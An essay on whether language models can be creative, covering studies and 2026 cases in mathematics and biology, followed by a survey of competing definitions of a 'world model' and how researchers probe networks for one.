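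Recombining existing ideas can be creative, if achievements like the printing press and the theory of natural selection count as creative. Gutenberg's press combined cast metal type with a screw press like those already used to make wine. Charles Darwin arrived at natural selection after he read Thomas Malthus on population and connected it with what he knew about animal breeding. Alfred Russel Wallace, who reached the same theory independently, also credited Malthus. These examples weaken a common argument against creativity in language models, which claims that the models only recombine their training text and that recombination isn't creative. They count against the second claim, not the first.

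A defender of the argument could reply that people also transform the rules, but Bolyai and Lobachevsky rearranged existing parts too when they kept most of Euclid's assumptions and replaced one with its opposite. The argument depends on how large the parts are. Models only recombine single words, but so does every human author, and it is an open question whether models only recombine whole ideas or passages.

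The human examples show that combinations are easy to produce but good ones are rare. Ten thousand ideas make about 50 million pairs, nearly all of them useless. Darwin spent about twenty years gathering evidence for his combination before he published it. A system that produces combinations therefore also needs a way to recognise the valuable ones.

### Open-endedness

Creativity can be a single event, whereas science keeps producing new results that build on earlier ones. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offered a definition for systems of this second kind. A system is open-ended for a particular observer if the sequence of things it produces, which they call artifacts, is both novel and learnable. The observer sees the artifacts one by one and uses them to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error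 in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that an observer who stops learning at any moment will always have harder-to-predict artifacts ahead. The second means that seeing more past artifacts always improves the observer's predictions. An average error of T/t, for instance, would satisfy both. After the observer has seen ten artifacts, the error would be 2 for the 20th and 4 for the 40th. After twenty artifacts, the error for the 40th would fall to 2.

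Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. Once the observer has gradually learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the television fails the novelty requirement. If someone keeps switching it to a new and unrelated kind of noise, the surprises continue, but seeing earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict later ones, so the television fails the learnability requirement.

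A system that repeats itself fails as well. If a program prints the same twelve poems in the same order forever, then after a few rounds the observer predicts every poem perfectly, and no later poem can produce a larger error. Strictly speaking, learnability fails too, because an error of zero cannot get smaller.

By this definition AlphaGo was open-ended for human players while it trained, though only within Go. Its successive versions made winning moves that professionals would have thought unlikely, and people who studied its play got better against it. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the time scale. AdA, an agent that learned many tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, produced little that was new after about a month of training.

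Hughes and colleagues argue that language models trained on a fixed body of text are not open-ended, because an observer who can model that text will eventually find nothing new in the output. The argument is valid but narrow, since no mathematician or biologist could model everything in a large language model's training text. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that a model may therefore seem open-ended to people. They also suggest that feeding a model's results back into its input, along with an external test of their quality, could overcome the limit.

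Open-endedness isn't the same as creativity, because the definition accounts for value only through the observer's choice of what to predict. A system that invented ever more intricate conspiracy theories could meet both of the definition's conditions.

### Planning a surprise one token at a time

To measure originality, Nagarajan and colleagues invented small tasks with known training data. In one of them, a hidden network links "parents" to their "children", and the model sees examples that consist of two children followed by the parent they share. This has the same structure as the riddle, with "shoes" and "spies" as the children and "sneakers" as the parent. The model then has to produce new examples. Its score is

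creativity = (number of different outputs that are correct and absent from the training data) / (number of all outputs)

If 600 of 1,000 outputs copy the training data, 100 are wrong and the other 300 include 200 different ones, the score is 0.2.

The natural way to make up such a riddle is to choose the punchline first and then two words that lead to it. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training discourages this. When the model has to predict "sneakers", the correct "shoes" and "spies" are already in its input, so it only has to find the word linked to both. It learns this shortcut quickly, and training then does little to teach it to plan the punchline. Without a plan, it has to learn directly which second child can follow the first. With 100 parents of 50 children each, a model that plans has to learn 5,000 links, while one that doesn't has to see about 250,000 pairs.

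The results fit this argument. The researchers trained Gemma, a Google model with two billion weights, partly to predict all the tokens of an example at once, without seeing the correct earlier tokens. Its creativity score rose nearly fivefold on the sibling task and on a similar task of finding triangles in a network. The model trained only to predict the next token failed mostly because it copied its training data.

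In a second experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues put a meaningless random string before each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings when generating text. Its outputs varied widely even when it always picked the most probable token. The researchers don't know why this works, but suggest that the string may help the model select one idea before it starts to write.

The models were small and the tasks artificial, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink with more training data. When they tried the method on news summaries, diversity rose only slightly, and only in the larger models. They also didn't test chains of thought. A reasoning model could write "sneakers" in its chain first and then look for the two words, which would turn the riddle into the easier version. That wouldn't help as much with triangles, because all three points have to fit together and no order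 is easier than another. The experiment shows that next-token training is an inefficient way to learn this kind of planning, but it's unclear whether a large reasoning model still has the weakness.

### Sameness within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) presents evidence that a language model gives similar answers when it receives the same open-ended request many times, and that different models also give answers similar to one another's. In its main example, many models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers reportedly fell into just two clusters. The paper describes this sameness as a long-term threat to human creativity.

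Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined three of the paper's central results. They did not find two clusters of metaphors for time, either when they sorted the metaphors by what each compared time to (a river, for instance) or when they used several statistical methods. They also objected that the original paper had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, since two metaphors for time will always have more in common than a metaphor and a recipe. A smaller effect remained after they allowed for this. They also found that a different prompt reliably increased variety, although the original paper had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models.

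Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim to have settled whether the effect is real. For human creativity, the most relevant comparison would be with a group of people answering the same request. For discovery, sameness matters because it wastes attempts. The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, but if a thousand attempts at an open problem all follow the same idea, they are little more useful than one.

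### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Novelty is easier to judge from a description than value is. Earlier studies had found that experts sometimes rated research ideas from language models as more novel than those of other experts. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues tested whether such ideas also lead to better research. They recruited 43 researchers, gave each an idea at random, written either by an expert or by a model, and had them carry it out. They then compared reviewers' scores for the finished projects with the scores for the ideas alone. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average changes:

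| Measure | Change for models' ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, the models' ideas scored higher on expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards they scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, although that difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that the models' scores fell more is therefore stronger than the evidence that their ideas ended up worse.

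The way the ideas were produced may explain part of the fall. The system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ran a tournament to pick the best. Such a tournament selects ideas that sound good, some of which will sound better than they are. In Boden's terms, the model could produce combinations that looked new, but neither the model nor the expert reviewers could reliably tell from a description which ones would work.

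### AlphaEvolve's loop of proposal and selection

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, leaves that judgement to an automatic test. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it maintains a population of computer programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem, and improves them in a loop modelled on natural selection. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps in more detail:

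1. A person writes instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that gives each candidate a score.
2. The system picks some programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The system runs the new program and the evaluator scores the result.
5. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

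Step 5 also preserves some variety, because a population of near-copies would stop improving. One method keeps several groups of programs that develop mostly separately. Another keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if the short one scores lower.

Suppose a mathematician wants to place 20 points in a square so that the two closest points are as far apart as possible. The evaluator measures the smallest distance between any two points, which takes a fraction of a second. The language model can then write thousands of bad programs without spoiling the result, because the evaluator discards them. But if the evaluator doesn't also check that the points are inside the square, the highest-scoring program will place points far outside it.

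People therefore contribute more than the list suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals as they discovered constraints they hadn't thought to state. The model generates variations, the evaluator's scores determine which are kept, and people decide what counts as better. This is exploratory creativity in a space that people have defined. The loop is also not open-ended on a single problem, because the score has a maximum and improvements run out as the programs approach it.

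### Open problems with a proof checker

Mathematics has a general evaluator in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The check shows whether a proof is valid, but not how close a failed attempt came.

It also can't show whether a result is new. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes a case from October 2025, when an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these problems, replied that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful work, but the ideas were not new in history.

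Epoch AI built a benchmark that deals with several of these difficulties. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Bloom chose 68 of his favourite problems for it, all unsolved as of August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) quotes his condition that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and must produce a complete Lean proof or disproof. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

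Of the five models in the first run, only GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It solved 2 of the 68 problems, one by finding a counterexample. Epoch then gave it more attempts, often with larger budgets, and its total rose to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
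| 548 | proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Each successful attempt was cheap, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra attempted most of the other problems two to five times and failed each time. Under these conditions, it solved two of the problems every time, three some of the time, and the rest never.

The test probably underestimates the model's mathematical ability, because a formal proof can be far longer than an ordinary one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. That proof was 18 pages long, but its Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

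People chose the Erdős problems, and people or other programs translated them into Lean. The model had access to earlier papers and supplied the whole argument. Searching for a counterexample is exploratory creativity, because the rules define exactly what would count as one. The May disproof was also partly combinational, since it applied a known deep theorem to a question about points and distances. To classify the three proofs, mathematicians would have to work out where the main ideas came from.

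### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. If each family answers one problem, the manuscripts cover about 9% of the problems posed. The model's true success rate may differ, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, and some may be wrong.

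OpenAI's first withdrawals, of three preprints, came a day after it released 722 manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

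About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some serious errors, mainly among those without a Lean proof. By October 29, Epoch counted 17 of the 68 problems in Bloom's independently chosen set as solved, many of them by these manuscripts.

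Even a valid Lean proof leaves work for mathematicians. SiliconANGLE (2026), writing about ten earlier OpenAI results, pointed out that someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters. The Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found this mismatch in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

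News reports also disagree about whether an advisory group of mathematicians approved the results. Engadget reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the group had confirmed them, but International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the group had not endorsed them. The second account fits better with the withdrawals.

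People's contribution is less clear here than in Epoch's test. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Sutherland advises treating the claim as unverified until others can use the model. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model chose some of the questions itself, because those questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did part of the work that people did in the Erdős test and in AlphaEvolve.

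Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to follow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A correct proof that experts can't understand is new and may be valuable, but doesn't help them predict or find the next one. By Hughes and colleagues' definition, a stream of such proofs would fail the learnability condition for human observers, even if another model could learn from it.

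So far the manuscripts contain no clear case of transformational creativity. Later in October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If the disproof holds up, it will overturn an assumption that many other results depend on. But it uses the existing definitions and rules of proof, whereas Bolyai and Lobachevsky changed what geometers meant by a geometry. Lean does allow a model to introduce new concepts, and some of these proofs may contain one that changes how mathematicians think, but mathematicians would have to understand the proofs to find out.

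### Research without an automatic check

Many research questions have no evaluator. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two AI papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute for each question. The papers' authors, who had worked on the same questions for months, judged the results.

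The agents did all the engineering without help. People had done what is often a large part of the creative work by supplying the questions, but the agents still made no substantial progress on them.

Two papers are a small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The poor results may also reflect the limits of the models available at the time, rather than show that models discover things only where a program can check them. The study appeared in July, before GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of that summer, also solved none of the Erdős problems, even with a proof checker. Repeating the study with a newer model would show how much of the difference comes from the lack of a checker.

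### The dispute over an enzyme system

Biology lies between these cases because laboratory experiments can test an idea but take time and skilled people. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result of its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system since adapted for gene editing, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA.

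Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to the gene for a known enzyme and the gene for an unknown protein. Human scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory experiments.

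The enzyme was already known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic credits Claude with recognising that the repeats and the additional protein were parts of a larger system. Nobody yet knows what the system does. The search was exploratory, and the comparison with CRISPR, which made the pattern seem worth following up, was combinational.

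A few days later Mestre, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the credit. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the announced finding matched their work. Anthropic denied that Claude's result came from that work.

Independent discovery is plausible, since the sequences were in a database that other groups could search, and a team at Stanford had separately described a comparable system. In that case Claude's finding was creative in that it was new to Claude, even if the Copenhagen team made it first. If the Copenhagen team's conversations had reached the model, through its training data or in some other way, Claude may have contributed little more than GPT-5 did when it found the papers that Bloom had missed. Outsiders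 can't tell which happened, because only Anthropic has the training data and the full record of what the agents received. Two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem made a similar accusation against OpenAI, which also denied it.

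## What "world model" can mean

A high score or a new theorem shows what a language model can do, but not whether it does it with an internal model of the world. The best-known argument that language models have one is Sutskever's. He gave it in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. With one step added that he took for granted, the argument in the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) runs as follows:

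1. Text is a projection of the world, roughly as a shadow is a projection of an object.
2. To predict text very well, a network has to learn some representation of the process that produced it.
3. More compute and data improve prediction.
4. Training at a large enough scale therefore produces a world model.

Scaling laws support the third premise over the range researchers have tested, so the dispute is mostly about the other two. A projection can lose a lot of information. For example, a coin and a tin can cast the same round shadow, so someone could predict the shadow perfectly and know nothing about the tin's height.

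The MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*, offers some support for the second premise. In an example from 2020, GPT-3 received a story in which Janet wants to buy Jack a top and Penny objects that he already has one. The model continued with "He will get a top", and then had Janet offer again to get him one. The grammar and the characters were right, but the conversation made no sense. A writer who kept track of who owns what, worked out what could happen next and then described it would not make this mistake. Andreas calls this method a good way to generate text and "maybe the only way" to do so reliably. Newer models handle the example correctly, which could be because they keep track of such things or because they have more and better heuristics.

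*What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* summarises a theoretical result that gives conditions under which the second premise would hold. The result assumes an idealised learner that always picks the simplest solution that fits its data. With only one task, a direct shortcut is never more complicated than first working out the hidden facts behind the data. For example, someone who only ever has to solve equations like x³ = a can take cube roots and doesn't need the general formula for cubics. With many tasks, it can be simpler to work out the hidden facts once and reuse them, but the learner is sure to recover the true facts only if the tasks tend to depend on them in simple ways. Predicting text amounts to a great many tasks at once, which favours Sutskever's argument. However, the theorem doesn't establish that text has the required kind of tasks, or that gradient descent is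 biased strongly enough towards simple solutions.

### Which premise each critic rejects

Sutton told Patel that language models don't gain a model of the world by imitating people. People have such a model, but a system that imitates them can predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He uses "world model" to mean a transition model, which is an agent's belief about the consequences of its actions. In his account, this is one of an agent's four parts. The others choose actions, estimate how well things are going and work out what situation the agent is in.

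His contrast is convincing for text that gives opinions, but less so for text that records events. Suppose a student's notebook reads "We dropped the ball from 20 metres and it landed after 2.0 seconds". The student recorded what happened, so predicting the number from the words before it means predicting the event. People are also part of the world, and Sutskever counts their hopes and motives among the things a network learns about.

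Patel objected that a language model can predict a user's reply when asked. Sutton didn't count this as a substantive prediction, since the network doesn't learn from the actual reply. But a transition model doesn't have to learn from outcomes. A flight simulator with fixed equations, for example, predicts what an aircraft will do without learning from its prediction errors.

Sutskever has also replied to the charge that a system that predicts people can only copy them. In another interview, Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he suggested asking a good enough network what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. The answer would be useful only if the network could extrapolate beyond the people who wrote its training text. The critics dispute whether it can.

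Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that the projection contains enough. In a line quoted in Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it were trained until the heat death of the universe. Like Sutton, LeCun uses "world model" to mean a system that predicts the effects of actions. *From Tokens to States* (Dubois, 2026) reports that a 2022 paper by LeCun contrasts "word models" with world models and proposes networks that predict an abstract description of the next observation, given what the agent does. Many current models also train on images, so the claim about language alone does not apply to them.

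The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, also rejects the second premise, but he means a different kind of model. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities. His examples include a database of addresses, the list of objects and positions in a video game, and an ant's running record of its position relative to its nest. He argues that language models can predict a lot of text by imitation alone. For instance, thousands of web pages give the usual first moves of a chess game, so a program can repeat them without any record of where the pieces are. When he asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly said no, but in a reader's game it jumped a queen over a knight.

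The chess example bears directly on Marcus's definition, because a stable representation of the board and the rules should have prevented the move. He also argues that nobody can point to where a language model stores everything it knows about a particular person. This is weaker evidence, because his definition doesn't require the representation to be in one place, and nobody can point to such a place in a human brain either.

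Mitchell neither accepts nor rejects Sutskever's conclusion. She describes people's world models as compressed models that capture causes, can be run as simulations and yield predictions. She knew of little evidence that language models had detailed world models of this kind. In a 2022 survey she cites, language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

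These disagreements are partly about facts, such as how much text leaves out about the world, and partly about what "world model" means. Sutton and LeCun require a world model to predict the results of actions. Marcus requires stable records of things, Mitchell requires causal simulations, and Sutskever requires only a usable, compressed representation. A network could therefore meet Sutskever's requirement without meeting any of the others.

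### States and transitions

In the 1940s the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that the mind carries small-scale models of reality, which it uses to anticipate events. AI researchers tried to build such models by hand, but by the late 1980s Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model", as Quanta Magazine recounts. The term "world model" has since acquired several meanings. Prominent researchers on a panel at a 2025 workshop on world models gave substantially different answers when the moderator asked what they meant by it.

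Reinforcement learning has the most exact definition. A world model there consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function, which gives the odds of each next state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it for a given environment as

sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the action, and the dot stands for any possible next state. Suppose a robot pushes a cup that stands 10 centimetres from the edge of a table. Each push moves the cup 2 centimetres closer, except that one time in ten the robot's finger slips and the cup stays put. Then p(8 | 10, push) = 0.9 and p(10 | 10, push) = 0.1. A program with this function can work out that two pushes have an 81% chance of leaving the cup at 6 centimetres, without touching the cup. It can compare whole plans in this way before it acts.

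An agent rarely sees the complete state. A camera in front of the cup, for example, can't show whether anything is behind it. A learned world model therefore often predicts the next observation from past observations and actions and the present action. Zhu distinguishes this from a predictor that leaves out the present action. If half the cars in a set of videos turn left at a junction, such a predictor will give a left turn a 50% chance. A driver planning a route needs to know what will happen after turning the wheel to the left, but the predictor only gives an average over the different ways drivers turned the wheel.

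Text falls between the two, because it often describes actions and their results. Zhu points out that next-token prediction can train several abilities, depending on the preceding text. After "She let go of the glass and it", the model has to predict a consequence. After "The glass broke because she", it has to infer an action from its result, and after "She was thirsty, so she", it has to choose an action that serves a purpose. Next-token prediction can therefore teach a model something about consequences, although only as people describe them.

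### The look-up table, the map, the orrery and the simulator

Andreas suggests comparing models by the questions they can answer. For example, he arranges models of the solar system on a scale, with a look-up table at the bottom. The table holds answers only to a fixed list of questions.

A reader can use a map to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance. For example, a map of the planets' sizes and distances lets them work out how much farther Saturn is from the Sun than Mercury is. But the map is a still picture, so it can't show where the planets will be in three weeks.

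An orrery is a mechanical model whose planets move round the Sun when someone turns a crank. It can show when the next eclipse will occur. But its makers fixed the orbits when they built it, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places.

A simulator that calculates the gravitational forces between the bodies can answer that question too. But it requires more of the user, who needs a computer and has to specify the starting conditions in detail. Andreas writes that someone could have made the map in the Stone Age and the orrery in a Renaissance goldsmith's workshop.

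In 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries, and thought they might be moving further up when they had tools or space to write out intermediate steps. As an example of what they lacked, he notes that researchers can alter a network's activations so that it treats Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, as the head of Apple, but this doesn't change who it takes to be the head of Google. Andreas compares this to cutting out a piece of a map and pasting it elsewhere. The rest of the map doesn't adjust, whereas a simulator would compute what else had to change.

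The scale also shows that a model needs a user. The reader of a map has to measure the distances, and the more work the reader does, the less of the answer comes from the map. When the model is inside a network, the rest of the network has to do the reader's work. Mitchell describes how this happens as a fascinating and poorly understood problem.

### Reading a simplified world off the activations

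Many experiments look for something like Andreas's map inside a network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines what such experiments have to find. Its example is a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner, and its definition compares two routes through a diagram.

Both routes start from the real living room, W. On one route, a camera turns the room into a picture, X, and the first part of the network turns the picture into activations, Z. A simple function g then reads a position on a floor plan, M, off the activations. The other route goes straight from the room to the floor plan, for example when a person measures the robot's position with a tape. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same place:

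φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Here φ₁ is the measurement with the tape, α is the camera, f₁ is the first part of the network, and the small circles mean that the functions apply in order from right to left. If the tape gives 2 metres from one wall and 3 from the other, and the activations give 2.1 and 2.9, the routes agree well enough, since a real network can't be expected to agree perfectly.

The function g is the probe, and it has to be simple. It is usually linear, a weighted sum of activations. If any function were allowed, researchers could always find a world model by choosing a probe and declaring its output to be the floor plan. A very powerful probe might also compute the state of the world itself instead of reading it from the network. A probe that could apply the rules of chess could reconstruct the board from a list of moves, so its success would not be evidence that the network represents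 the board. The measurement φ₁ has to be simple too, which in practice often means that a person can understand it. Li and colleagues admit that this is vague.

They then add conditions that rule out uninteresting cases. A world model counts as learned only if an equally simple function can't compute it from the input. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. One photograph of a pendulum shows only its position, but two in a row also reveal its speed, so a network that receives both hasn't learned the speed in this sense. According to a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens, 2n + 1 successive measurements of a single quantity are generally enough to reconstruct the state of a system with n variables.

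Text has the same difficulty, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of where places are, perhaps because "fjord" appears near the names of some cities and "desert" near others. When researchers reported that a probe could read the locations of cities from a language model's activations, Marcus objected in *muddles about models* that correlations with space are not a causal model of it, and that the resulting map put dozens of cities in the Atlantic. Li and colleagues conclude more mildly that more work would be needed to show that the network had learned the map. One check is to run the same probe on activations from a random function instead of the trained network. If the probe finds the map there too, finding it in the trained network doesn't show that training produced it.

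A world model is emergent, in their terms, if an equally simple function can't recover it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as positive or negative would be expected to represent whether a review is positive, and that representation isn't emergent because the label already contains the same information. Other researchers use "emergent" differently, for abilities that appear suddenly during training.

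A causal world model also affects what the network does. An accurate floor plan in the activations wouldn't be causal if the rest of the network ignored it. In a 2017 study, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron whose activation tracked how positive the review was. Fixing the neuron at one value made the network write positive text, and fixing it at another made it write negative text. The neuron controlled the text's sentiment but didn't determine each character. Li and colleagues would call the model M causally complete if it determined the whole output, but they don't expect anyone to find a causally complete model in ChatGPT.

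Finally, a local world model works only for some states of the world. A language model might track the liquids in a story about pouring beakers but have no comparable model for a story about a divorce. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

Their definition covers states but not the effects of actions, so it requires less than Sutton does. A network could meet every condition in it and still be unable to work out where the vacuum cleaner would be after a left turn.

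### Behaviour and structure

Under behavioural definitions, a system has a world model if its outputs are those that a correct model would give, regardless of what happens inside the system. A weak version requires only that each output be acceptable, such as a legal move or a real street. A stricter version also requires consistency. If two sequences of moves lead to the same chess position, the system should treat the same moves as legal after both. A system can meet the weak version without meeting the stricter one. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports on a study in which a network gave nearly perfect directions in New York without an accurate map of the city.

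Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed a definition that combines an internal structure with its use. Mitchell quotes one by Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who call world models "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things, relations and processes. A representation r preserves a relation R if there is a counterpart relation R′ such that

R(a, b) holds exactly when R′(r(a), r(b)) holds

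A map of the London Underground shows two stations as adjacent on a line exactly when they are adjacent on the actual line. The map does not preserve the distances between stations, but it helps passengers plan journeys because it preserves the relation they need. Yildirim and Paul also require a world model to have an efficient form, which rules out an enormous list of facts even if they are all true.

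### A look-up table for tic-tac-toe

Li and colleagues mention a simple program that fits some of these definitions but not others. It receives a sequence of tic-tac-toe moves, finds the sequence in a table and returns the position stored beside it. If games stop when someone wins, there are 549,945 possible sequences of one or more moves but only 5,478 different positions, including the empty board, so the table has on average about 100 rows for each position. For example, if X plays in the centre, O in a corner and X in the opposite corner, the position is the same as if X had made those two moves in the other order, but the program finds the two sequences in different rows.

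| Definition | Does the program have a world model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States and a transition function | Yes | It gives the right next position for every legal move |
| Andreas's scale | Only at the lowest point | It has stored every answer and can't handle a four-by-four board |
| Li and colleagues | No learned or emergent one | The position can be read directly off the input and is itself the output |
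| Behaviour | Yes | It never makes a mistake |
| Structure that guides behaviour | No | Nothing connects the rows that lead to the same position, and the table is far from efficient |

The transition function passes because its definition doesn't specify how a system calculates the next state. Andreas's scale is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A user could find out whether X can force a win, which is a question about how the game develops, by looking up thousands of sequences, but the user would then be doing most of the work of answering it.

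Whether a program has a world model under Li and colleagues' definition depends on the game as well as the program. Marks in tic-tac-toe never move, so adding up X's moves on a square shows whether X holds it, and that sum is a linear function of the input. By their definition, then, even a neural network that played perfectly couldn't have a learned world model of tic-tac-toe positions if it received the moves in this form. In Othello, a new disc can turn over discs that are already on the board, so adding up the moves doesn't give the position, which makes the Othello experiments a much better test.

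Anyone can learn everything about the program by reading its code and its table, so people who still disagree about whether it has a world model can only disagree about what the term means. With a trained network, they may also disagree about unknown facts, such as whether it treats two routes to the same position alike.

A table like this is possible only in a tiny world. Chess has more possible games than the observable universe has atoms, so a program that is always right about chess positions cannot have stored every game. In large worlds, good behaviour on unfamiliar cases is therefore evidence that a system has found some shorter description of the world. It is weaker evidence that the description is correct, since a large set of heuristics is also much shorter than a list of all games.

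### When the claim becomes trivial

In an opinion paper, Dubois argues that every language model is a world model, though a very restricted one. He starts from the definition in reinforcement learning and fills it in as follows:

- A state is any sequence of tokens.
- An action is the choice of one token.
- The transition function adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, with certainty.

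If the state is "Mangione plays the" and the action is "fl", the next state is "Mangione plays the fl". This fits the definition, so language models are a special case of world models.

The argument is valid, but it applies to too many things. A typewriter meets the same conditions, with the text on the page as the state and each key as an action, and so does a program that types random letters. An untrained network has the same transition function as GPT-4, so in this sense training contributes nothing to the world model. Dubois concedes that the transition is trivial and that only the way the model chooses the next token is interesting. The transition function describes only the text on the page, but Sutskever and his critics disagree about the world that the text describes.

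Dubois also writes that his view predicts rich representations inside language models, and he cites the Othello experiments as confirmation. But the fact that tokens are added to the end of a sequence implies nothing about a network's activations. The experiments support a claim about world models as Li and colleagues define them, and Dubois switches from one definition to the other without saying so. A better way to apply the reinforcement learning definition would be to treat the text as a series of observations of a hidden world. The test would then be how well the network's predictions reflect what is happening in that world, and an untrained network would do badly.

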